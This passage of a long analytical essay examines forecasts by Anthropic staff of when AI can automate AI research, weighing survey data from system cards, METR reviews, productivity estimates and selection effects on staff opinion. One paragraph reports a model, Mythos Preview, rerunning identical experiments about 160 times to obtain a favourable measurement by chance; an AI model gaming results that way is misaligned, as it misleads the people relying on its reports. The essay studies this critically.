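| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; 60%+ | |

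Only Mann, Clark and Kaplan (in his forecast about physicists) gave both a probability and a calendar date. Carlini and Daniela Amodei aren't in the table because neither has given a date.

The forecasts marked "No" could all come true on time even if Clark's does not. Kaplan's forecast about physicists, for example, has nearly the same date and odds as Clark's. But AI researchers need chips for their experiments and theoretical physicists mostly don't, so AI could replace one group years before the other.

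### Clark's numbers and the official forecast

We can compare the official forecast with Clark's if powerful AI could do virtually all AI research. In an analysis for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt concluded that it could. He allows that people might still settle an occasional trade-off, but too rarely to slow the work down.

If he is right, powerful AI can't exist until AI can do the research. So for any date,

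P(powerful AI exists) ≤ P(AI can do all AI research)

Clark gave the right-hand side a 30% chance by the end of 2027. Anyone who accepts both his estimate and Greenblatt's interpretation must therefore put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 30%.

The real limit is a good deal lower, because most of 2027 comes after "early 2027". Greenblatt takes the phrase to mean the first third of the year. Clark didn't expect the event in 2026, so nearly all of his 30% belongs to 2027. If we spread it evenly over the year, the first four months get

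0.30 × 4/12 = 0.10

or 10%. Greenblatt also allows a more generous interpretation, the first half of the year, which would make it 15%. An even spread is probably generous too. Clark expects progress to speed up, which would put more of the 30% late in the year.

In September 2025 Clark confirmed that something like the official forecast still stood. Eight months later, he gave figures that implied it had about a 10% chance of coming true. Greenblatt, who wrote his analysis to argue against the forecast, put the chance at 6% and assumed that Anthropic meant 50%. Clark's implied figure is much closer to Greenblatt's 6%.

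The simplest way to reconcile the two is to suppose that Clark changed his mind in between. Anthropic's own wording had become vaguer by March 2026, so others there may have changed their minds too.

Another possibility is that Anthropic meant a chance lower than 50%. Greenblatt notes that some of the company's statements use words like "could" and sound more like a chance of about 25%. That would make the gap smaller, but 25% is still two and a half times the highest chance consistent with Clark's figures.

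Greenblatt also considers two weaker things Anthropic might have meant by "powerful AI". In the first, the term covers a range of ability, and the forecast is for when AI reaches the bottom of that range, while Dario Amodei's description fits the middle or top. Greenblatt thinks this would make the forecast "pretty misleading", because the company's submission to the White House describes powerful AI much as Amodei does. In the second, AI could do any one job as well as a Nobel laureate but would lack the variety of thinking in a large company, so it would still need a lot of human help to run a whole research programme. Greenblatt sets this aside because it fits badly with the phrase "a country of geniuses".

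The second version seems better than he allows. A million copies of one model might all have the same blind spots, and Clark thinks AI research needs some "heterodox insights". So Nobel-level AI could arrive in early 2027 while people still directed AI research into 2028. But a country of geniuses that can't run its own research is much less dramatic than what Anthropic described to the government.

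Clark also sets a slightly stricter standard than Greenblatt. Clark requires AI research with no human involved, while Greenblatt would accept rare human involvement. AI might meet Greenblatt's standard a few months earlier, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 10% and 50% forecasts.

Greenblatt would count the official forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, or the vast majority of remote office work. He expects AI research to be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

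Anthropic's firmer claim, that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029, is also hard to reconcile with Clark's figures. Greenblatt thinks the wording implies a chance of perhaps 80%. Clark puts the chance of AI that can build its own successor at "60%+", with a deadline three weeks earlier. The two forecasts are consistent only if "60%+" means about 80% and powerful AI follows almost immediately once AI can build its own successor.

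### Mann, Kaplan and Douglas beside Clark

Mann and Clark both seem to favour 2028. If Mann meant superintelligence in the full sense and a date of the end of 2028, though, their numbers fit together only if progress then becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is harder to build than powerful AI, so on Greenblatt's interpretation it also has to come after AI can do all AI research. Mann's 50% would require superintelligence to arrive by the end of 2028 in

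0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83

or 83% of the cases in which Clark's event happens by then.

Clark's 60 points are split evenly between the period up to the end of 2027 and the year 2028. If every system that arrives by the end of 2027 leads to superintelligence within the following year, that accounts for 30 of Mann's 50 points. The other 20 have to come from systems that arrive during 2028, so two-thirds of those would have to produce superintelligence by the end of that year. If their arrivals are spread evenly over the year, superintelligence has to follow within about four months.

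Karnofsky gives only even odds that AI will advance by several years' worth of progress in the six to 12 months after it matches human researchers. One person would find it hard to hold this view along with Mann's and Clark's. The three views are compatible if Mann meant only an AI that could pass his economic Turing test, since such an AI might still be unable to run AI research, but then he and Clark are predicting different things for 2028.

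Kaplan's April 2025 forecast is closer to Clark's. Clark's figures imply a 40% chance by the end of April 2028 (30% before 2028, plus a third of the 30% for 2028). Kaplan thought human-level AI was likely by about then. If he meant a chance of just over 50%, and by human-level AI meant AI that could do AI research, he was only slightly more confident than Clark, who had 13 more months of evidence.

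Douglas thought AI was "very likely" to be able to serve as a drop-in office worker by May 2027. Based on Clark's figures, the chance of automated AI research by then is only 10% to 13%. Both can be right if office work is much easier to automate than research. But entry-level researchers at Anthropic also work at computers, so if Douglas is right about office work, AI should be able to do at least the junior research jobs by about then.

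No single set of probabilities underlies all of these statements, so it would be a mistake to count them as repeated forecasts of the same date. Colleagues are free to disagree, and some of the statements are a year apart.

### How many of their colleagues expect powerful AI by early 2027?

In November 2025 Greenblatt wrote in a footnote that he wasn't aware of anyone at Anthropic with timelines as short as early 2027 except Clark and Dario Amodei. He thought many others there had timelines that were only somewhat longer.

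Greenblatt doesn't work at Anthropic and can only know the views of people who have shared them in public or with him, so he might have missed someone with a very short timeline who kept quiet about it. But his remark fits what staff have said in public. Mann's forecast of 2028 and Kaplan's of two to three years are both "somewhat" later than early 2027.

Six months later, Clark's figures implied that the early 2027 forecast was unlikely to come true. Unless he meant something weaker by "powerful AI", that leaves Amodei as the only one of the two people Greenblatt named who holds that forecast. The official forecast therefore looks more like Amodei's personal view than Anthropic's, at least judging by the people whose opinions are known.

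The phrase "only somewhat longer" is less informative. It could mean 2028 or 2031, and Greenblatt doesn't say how many people he had in mind. He thought AI at least as capable as powerful AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, so he was presumably describing people who expected it sooner than he did.

### Asking staff whether Claude could replace a junior colleague

Most Anthropic employees have never given an interview about when they expect transformative AI. The closest thing to a poll of them is a question the company has asked small groups of technical staff about some of its new models. It publishes the answers in each model's system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results.

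The question comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An earlier version required extra precautions for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic used to rule this out with automated tests, but by late 2025 its models were passing most of them, so it started asking its researchers whether a model could do their work.

| Model | People asked | First answers | After follow-up |
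|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 18 | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none thought it crossed the threshold | No follow-up reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 2 said it could already replace an entry-level researcher; 3 said this was likely within three months; 11 said unlikely | Anthropic counted nobody as saying yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | No follow-up |

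For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 participants, mainly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code the most. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research work. Anthropic would clear the model if fewer than half of them (at most eight) said it could completely automate a junior researcher, and if their median estimate of how much it multiplied their productivity was below three.

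By the time of Opus 4.6, the survey had become the main evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a group of 16 that deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because the company worried that heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. But people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

Anthropic asked this group whether there was a better than 50% chance that three months of improvements to tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher, a grade it calls L4. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep working through a long task.

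Anthropic contacted all five people who gave an answer other than "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. For instance, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summarized the results by saying that 0 of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

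This overstates what the follow-up found. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer the question. It expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

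Anthropic was probably right that the first answers were too optimistic. Two months later it judged that Mythos Preview, a more capable model, did not seem close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers. The three people who expected Opus 4.6 to replace entry-level researchers by May were almost certainly wrong, if they meant it literally.

Anthropic didn't contact anyone after the Mythos Preview survey, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. This makes the two sets of first answers easier to compare. Five of 16 people (31%) said something other than "unlikely" about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) gave Mythos Preview at least even odds, so the share was no higher for the better model. Staff may have raised their standards as they got used to stronger models, but with groups this small the result could also be chance. The threshold in the question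 also changed slightly, from a chance of more than 50% to a chance of 50%.

Staff said Mythos Preview was still worse than an entry-level colleague at managing an ambiguous task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. In one case, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance.

Anthropic called the survey results consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that this was the wrong test, because the results didn't rule out that it was one either. He is right that the survey, in which one person in 18 said the model could already do the job, is compatible with both possibilities. But for Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mostly on its extensive daily use of the model and the failures it had seen. Zvi's objection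 applies more strongly to Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he reacted to that with "Yikes", though he thought every other company's system was worse.

The question has since become less important to Anthropic's rules. Its current policy covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams, which is a higher bar than replacing one junior employee. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't meet that bar because its abilities fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an argument that doesn't require asking staff again. The company has continued to release models, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions a joint system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The staff who answered about Mythos Preview had not yet used any of these newer models.

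### What the answers imply about dates

The survey question is about one model over three months. Someone with Clark's probabilities would probably have answered "unlikely" for Opus 4.6, since he didn't expect AI to build its own successor in 2026, and someone who expects that in 2045 would have given the same answer. The answers can only distinguish people who think junior researchers are about to become replaceable from everyone else.

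An employee could also answer "unlikely" and still expect the next model to succeed. In the system card where it counted nobody as saying yes, Anthropic also wrote that it expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold. This was a short timeline, though the company didn't define "near future".

A "yes" would not show that Clark's event is near, either. Even if AI could replace every entry-level researcher, senior staff might still have to choose the projects and judge the results. Most of the people who said yes withdrew or qualified their answer when asked about it.

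The lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", also covered a wide range of views. A person who thought the chance was 1% and a person who thought it was 40% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had seen a 40% chance of Anthropic's junior jobs becoming replaceable by May, the company could still have reported a unanimous "unlikely".

### METR's criticisms

METR saw the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations, which Anthropic had not published. It rated each problem it found as minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical.

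It rated the lack of any answer below "<50%" as significant, and recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or allowing a write-in percentage. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI sped them up. The survey task was harder, since staff had to guess how good a new model might become after three months of improvements.

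METR rated the survey's wording a minor problem. Respondents could see from the title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which an unsure employee could easily take as a hint.

It gave the same rating to the follow-up. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, and an employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a private conversation than on a form. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries.

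The larger problem with the follow-up is that it could move the result in only one direction. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" might have become more optimistic if Anthropic had asked them to reconsider. Perhaps they had imagined a harder threshold, just as some of the five had imagined an easier one. It would have been fairer to contact everybody, or a random few from each side.

Anthropic has acknowledged a similar bias elsewhere. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. The company noted that it had mainly checked positive claims. Its findings are a good reason to doubt excited first impressions, but they don't show that sceptics' first impressions were more accurate.

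METR also rated the small sample as a minor issue. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which limited METR's independence, but it made no redactions and allowed a critical review to appear.

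### How much can 16 or 18 people tell us?

Suppose the people surveyed had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff. We could then estimate a range for the share of all technical staff who would have given the same answer. A standard method for small samples is the Wilson interval. If a share p of n people give an answer, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

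where z is 1.96. For five people out of 16, the middle of the interval is 34.9% and the margin is 20.7 points either way.

| Result | Share | 95% range for all technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: 5 of 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely" | 31% | 14% to 56% |
| Opus 4.6: 0 of 16, as Anthropic reported after follow-up | 0% | 0% to 19% |
| Mythos Preview: 1 of 18 said it was already a drop-in replacement | 6% | 1% to 26% |
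| Mythos Preview: 5 of 18 said it already was, or gave it even odds | 28% | 12% to 51% |

Judging by the first answers about Opus 4.6, anywhere from a small minority to slightly more than half of the technical staff could have thought that replacing a junior researcher with the model was likely or already possible. Even if we accept Anthropic's count of zero, nearly a fifth could have believed that the model would soon be able to replace one.

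The true uncertainty is larger because these were not random samples. The Opus 4.5 group was mostly very heavy users. The Opus 4.6 group was broader, but Anthropic still chose where to look for participants. The formula can't correct for this or for a leading question.

### What engineers expected for their own careers

In August 2025 Anthropic's researchers also surveyed a larger group of staff, 132 engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). The interviewers asked people how they imagined their future roles, but the published answers contain no dated forecasts.

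Many staff found it hard to say what their careers would look like in a few years. One felt optimistic for now but thought that in the long term "AI will end up doing everything". Another expected to become responsible for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes", which assumes that a person will still need to be in charge. A team lead said nobody knows what will happen and the important thing is to be adaptable. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, though the best models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

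Staff in the study found the next few years hard to predict, which is some evidence that not everybody at Anthropic privately expects to be redundant by 2028. But the study can't show whether the typical engineer agreed with Clark, because "in the long term" could mean five years or 25.

Press coverage made the engineers sound more certain than they were. The headline of *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) included one engineer's comment about coming to work to put themselves out of a job, but the engineer had said that it "kind of feels like" that. The headline left out another engineer, who was generally very optimistic about where the profession was heading.

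The sample was larger than in the system cards but still not random. Posts on internal message channels brought in 68 responses. Anthropic also wrote directly to 207 people on 20 teams, and 64 of them replied. It then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People with strong feelings about Claude may well have answered sooner than others.

Anthropic asked employees for their names and teams in its *Claude at Work Survey*, so the responses weren't anonymous. It warned that people might have exaggerated Claude's benefits as a result. The lack of anonymity could also have affected what they said about the future, since some employees might not want to tell their employer that they expect its product to make them irrelevant, and others might not want to sound doubtful about the product.

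An anonymous survey of a random sample of Anthropic staff could measure their timelines fairly easily. It would ask each person for the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. Clark has already given estimates for the first two dates. With 400 replies, a result of 31% would have a range of about 27% to 36%, instead of 14% to 56%. More than 500 employees signed a public letter about automated AI research in a single day, so 400 anonymous replies should be achievable.

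## Whether AI can take over research as well as engineering

Forecasters with early dates and those with late dates mostly agree that AI already does a great deal of the engineering at AI companies. People who expect AI to build its own successor by about 2028 tend to think that AI that can do the engineering will soon be able to choose and judge the research too, and that it will speed up progress a lot even before then. People who expect this in the 2040s usually doubt at least one of these two claims.

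### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose engineering takes half the time on a research project. If AI makes it ten times faster and changes nothing else, a project that took 100 days now takes 50 + 5 = 55. The speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Even instant engineering would only double the pace, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic cites it in its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, and gives an example from its own work, where human review of code has become a bottleneck now that staff produce so much more of it.

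Limited computing power lowers the figure further. An engineer who can set up experiments ten times faster still has to run them on the same chips. In his late 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

He later set out a rough formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If everyone at a company worked X times faster but had the same chips for experiments, he thinks research would go about X^0.55 times faster. He also credits research with only two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from training models on more chips, which faster staff don't affect. So

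pace of AI progress ≈ ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

If X is 4, progress is about 1.75 times faster. Doubling the pace of progress takes an X of about 5.3. The exponent is a guess, and Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, an X of 4 would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times faster.

To use the formula for faster engineering, we need to know whether extra code can make up for a shortage of human thought. The 100-day example assumes that it can't. Under that assumption, X is 1.8 and AI progress is only about 26% faster.

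Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks this assumption is too strict. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. If each hour of thought needed a fixed amount of code, people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their projects, and therefore their code. Since they wrote eight times as much, they must be using code differently, for example by trying many variations of an idea instead of picking one.

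Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model in which extra code partly replaces other work. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, their output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code would multiply output by about 2.8. Ten times as much would give an X of 3.2. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make AI progress about 59% faster, close to his earlier guess of 70%.

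Kwa's own central estimate for Anthropic is lower, at about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that would lower his estimate to around two. Researchers may also be writing code that has little value.

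### What "four times the output" means

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent said that, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

Greenblatt thought it was unclear what the figure of four meant. It could mean that Anthropic would find AI as useful as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. The company would then be close to doubling its pace of progress, which he thought very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess on this measure was 1.55, which by his formula makes AI progress only 18% faster. He also suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would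 answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Staff can honestly report a large multiple without the company gaining that much. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't have happened otherwise. If nobody would have spent four years on it, the company gained something useful, but not four years of its engineers' usual work. Tom Cunningham calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", according to Kwa. The poll question was meant to exclude them by covering only projects people would have done regardless, though Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought hard about the wording.

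Anthropic also claimed that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research estimates that a doubling would take about a fivefold gain, and Greenblatt understands that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, would say about eightfold. If staff really were working four times faster, a doubling was much closer than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's claim makes more sense if the fourfold figure mostly reflects people's impressions, but then the figure is weak evidence for an early date.

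Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR in October that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and because one person's gain isn't the whole company's. AI progress would be about three times faster under Greenblatt's formula if X really were 12.

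### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

How fast the models improve is a better test than what staff say about their own productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it was "well short of" a sustained, AI-driven doubling of its progress.

Anthropic's later estimates are higher. The Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. METR then calculated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its figure was higher mainly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR compared growth before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figure covers all improvement, whatever the cause.

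METR was confident that Anthropic had not got this acceleration by scaling up training compute any faster than before. If AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling, as METR very tentatively estimated, it would by itself have made progress about 1.8 times faster. Working backwards through Greenblatt's formula,

X = ((1.8 − ⅓) / ⅔)^(1/0.55) ≈ 4.2

METR's central estimate implies that AI was helping Anthropic in October about as much as if its staff were working four times faster. Greenblatt had called a figure of that size very unlikely for Mythos Preview. He had also said that if he came to believe it, his median estimate for when AI will match people at AI research would move from five years away to about two and a half. Counting from spring 2026, that is from 2031 to late 2028, which is about when Clark expects AI to be able to build its own successor.

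Greenblatt needn't revise his view completely. He was discussing the model Anthropic had in the spring, and METR was studying better ones half a year later. METR's range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, would put X anywhere from less than 2 to more than 9. METR's index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

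Even so, the result is a problem for forecasters who thought partial automation would hardly matter. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, in her own reading of METR's report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

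Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who hasn't publicly given a date, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to the statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

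A shortage of chips could still hold progress back, but Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth alone would multiply the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in that conclusion.

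According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes AI will get better at choosing what to research as quickly as it gets better at well-defined tasks.

### Choosing what to work on

*When AI builds itself* is Anthropic's fullest case that AI might eventually take over research as well as engineering. Clark co-wrote it with Marina Favaro, and Karnofsky gave feedback. It repeats much of the argument in Clark's May essay, including the Edison line, so its reasoning isn't independent support for his forecast. But it also contains new data from inside the company.

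Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Other software generated some of the rest, so people wrote less than 20% by hand. This is good evidence that AI has taken over typing the code, but much weaker evidence about research, because somebody still has to decide what the code should do.

Anthropic says its new employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced employees get a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic thinks Claude can now choose the method as well as carry it out, but that large gaps remain in choosing the goal. On the most open-ended coding tasks, which engineers had still chosen, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model counted a task as a success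 if the agent had clearly finished it without correction from the user.

Anthropic tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. It showed models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Opus 4.5's idea over the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

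This test is unusually useful because it uses problems real researchers faced, but Anthropic chose moments when the human's decision was poor. The judge also knew the human's decision had led to a detour, which may have made almost any alternative look good. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

We can combine the two results. Say researchers go off course in a share s of all such moments, and a model wins 64% of those and 20% of the others. It gives the better suggestion more than half the time only if

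0.64s + 0.20(1 − s) > 0.50

which requires s to be above 68%. Good researchers presumably don't choose badly two times in three, so Mythos Preview would still have been a poor replacement for them. It could be a very good adviser, though, if people could tell when to listen to it.

Anthropic's safety experiment with a team of agents, which Clark also cites, had a more favourable result. Two researchers spent about a week trying to train a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor, and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the problem had a clear score to improve. A score is harder to define for a question such as which problem a company should study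 next year.

Choosing which ideas to pursue may be getting more important. Anthropic says its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. If chips are limited, more of the value comes from picking the right ideas, and a system that generates a thousand mediocre experiments could make the problem worse. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said its acceleration came mostly from carrying out engineering, not from research judgment. Six months later, according to McCandlish, METR still concluded that AI couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

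Anthropic's best reply is that "research taste" may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. Researchers used to make most research decisions in their heads or in conversation, but they now make many of them in recorded sessions with an AI agent. Anthropic built its test from such records, and companies could presumably also use them to build training tasks that teach research taste. But many of the most important decisions take months to prove right or wrong, so there would be far fewer examples to learn from than there are for fixing bugs. Anthropic concedes that good judgment might not come from scaling up current methods.

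In his late 2025 analysis, Greenblatt also thought there might be a gap of one to four years between fully automating engineering and reaching powerful AI, though he had some sympathy for the view that the gap would be short. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them, and the last few skills may be especially hard to teach. Part of that gap would come after AI had learned to do the research, so his estimate doesn't rule out Clark's date.

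### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development was done by AI. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

The index's scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. "Leads" is AL4, which means that AI can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, with a person overseeing it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, but none was at AL5, the level that matters most for Clark's forecast.

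According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A Claude model might give other Claude models too much credit. The method might also miss human work that leaves no written record, such as an hour spent deciding that an experiment isn't worth running. The index may therefore be least reliable for the kind of work most relevant to whether AI can do research, which is what forecasters most need to know. People who know the projects could check a random sample of a few hundred ratings without being told what Claude had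 decided.

We shouldn't simply extend the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, because a task moves up to AL4 once AI can do most of it, so many tasks can cross that line together after a fairly small improvement in the models. The share also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% represented 26% of staff time and AI reduced that time to zero, with everything else unchanged, work would go 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times faster. Most of the gain METR measured would then have to come from work that people and AI do together. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. It also supports METR (2026), which complained in May that the company's February risk report had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

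### Results that should change people's minds

Clark should become less confident about 2028 if Claude leads nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 but still does none of it with full autonomy. An AI that will do all of the research a year later should by then be able to do at least some kinds alone. He should also become less confident if new models keep winning only about 20% of the time when researchers had already made a strong choice.

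Somebody who expects automated research in the 2040s should move to a much earlier date if human judges who don't know which suggestion came from the AI start to prefer the AI's in most of those cases. It would be even more convincing if a team of agents were given a budget and some chips, chose its own problem, and found something that Anthropic used in its next frontier model.

Someone who expects transformative AI early should reconsider the effect of partial automation if Anthropic's progress falls back towards its old pace while AI takes over more of the work. That would suggest that the past year's gains came from a few improvements that can't be repeated, or that chips had become the limit. Someone who expects it late should reconsider if progress keeps accelerating well beyond double the old pace, especially on messy tasks that a computer can't easily score.

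In late 2025 Greenblatt expected AI to make engineering at AI companies about 1.75 times faster by the end of 2026. He later estimated that Anthropic had already reached that speedup with Mythos Preview in the spring. He also wrote then that if progress was faster than he expected but too slow for powerful AI by March 2027, he would shorten his timeline and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. Progress has been roughly in that range, so the two timelines should move closer together.

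The most direct way to measure AI's effect would be to take it away from a random half of a company's researchers for a few weeks and compare the results. But according to Kwa, METR couldn't run a trial of this kind because many developers were too reluctant to work without AI. A company racing its rivals also has little reason to slow down half its staff.

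## How joining, staying and speaking shape the views heard from Anthropic

The evidence about AI research is compatible with both early and late dates, so it matters who is judging it. People at Anthropic who give dates mostly name early ones. They may be right, but there are also reasons why early dates would be common there whatever the evidence showed:

- People who expect transformative AI soon are likelier to apply.
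- People who disagree are likelier to leave.
- Colleagues who talk every day pick up each other's views.
- Shares in the company, and standing within it, reward belief in fast progress.
- The few employees who speak in public may not be typical.

Who joins Anthropic, who leaves and who speaks are selection effects, which change the opinions we hear from the company without changing anyone's mind. Colleagues and money can change what a person believes. But staff also have an information advantage, because they use new models before outsiders do.

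### Who joins

Suppose 20% of AI researchers have early timelines, and they are three times as likely as other researchers to join Anthropic. Their share of the recruits is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Early timelines are then more than twice as common among recruits as in the field. They would still be a minority view, and would become the majority only if the people who held them were more than four times as likely to join.

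Several filters in a row can have a much larger effect. If people with early timelines are three times as likely as others to go into AI safety, and those who do are again three times as likely to choose Anthropic, they are nine times as likely to end up there. They would make up 69% of the recruits who come through AI safety.

Nobody has measured these ratios, but Anthropic does hire for commitment to its mission of making the transition to advanced AI safe. Nick Lewis, who leads recruiting for its commercial teams, said the company was "comfortable turning away even top-tier talent" without that commitment. He made the remark in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an admiring article from a venture capital firm. Candidates for every job have a culture interview. About 88% of people offered a technical job accept, so most of the sorting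 must happen earlier, when people decide whether to apply and Anthropic decides who gets an offer.

This is good evidence of selection, but only weak evidence that it favors early dates. People who think AI is overrated probably wouldn't apply, but someone who expects it to transform the world in 2045 could believe in the mission as sincerely as Clark does.
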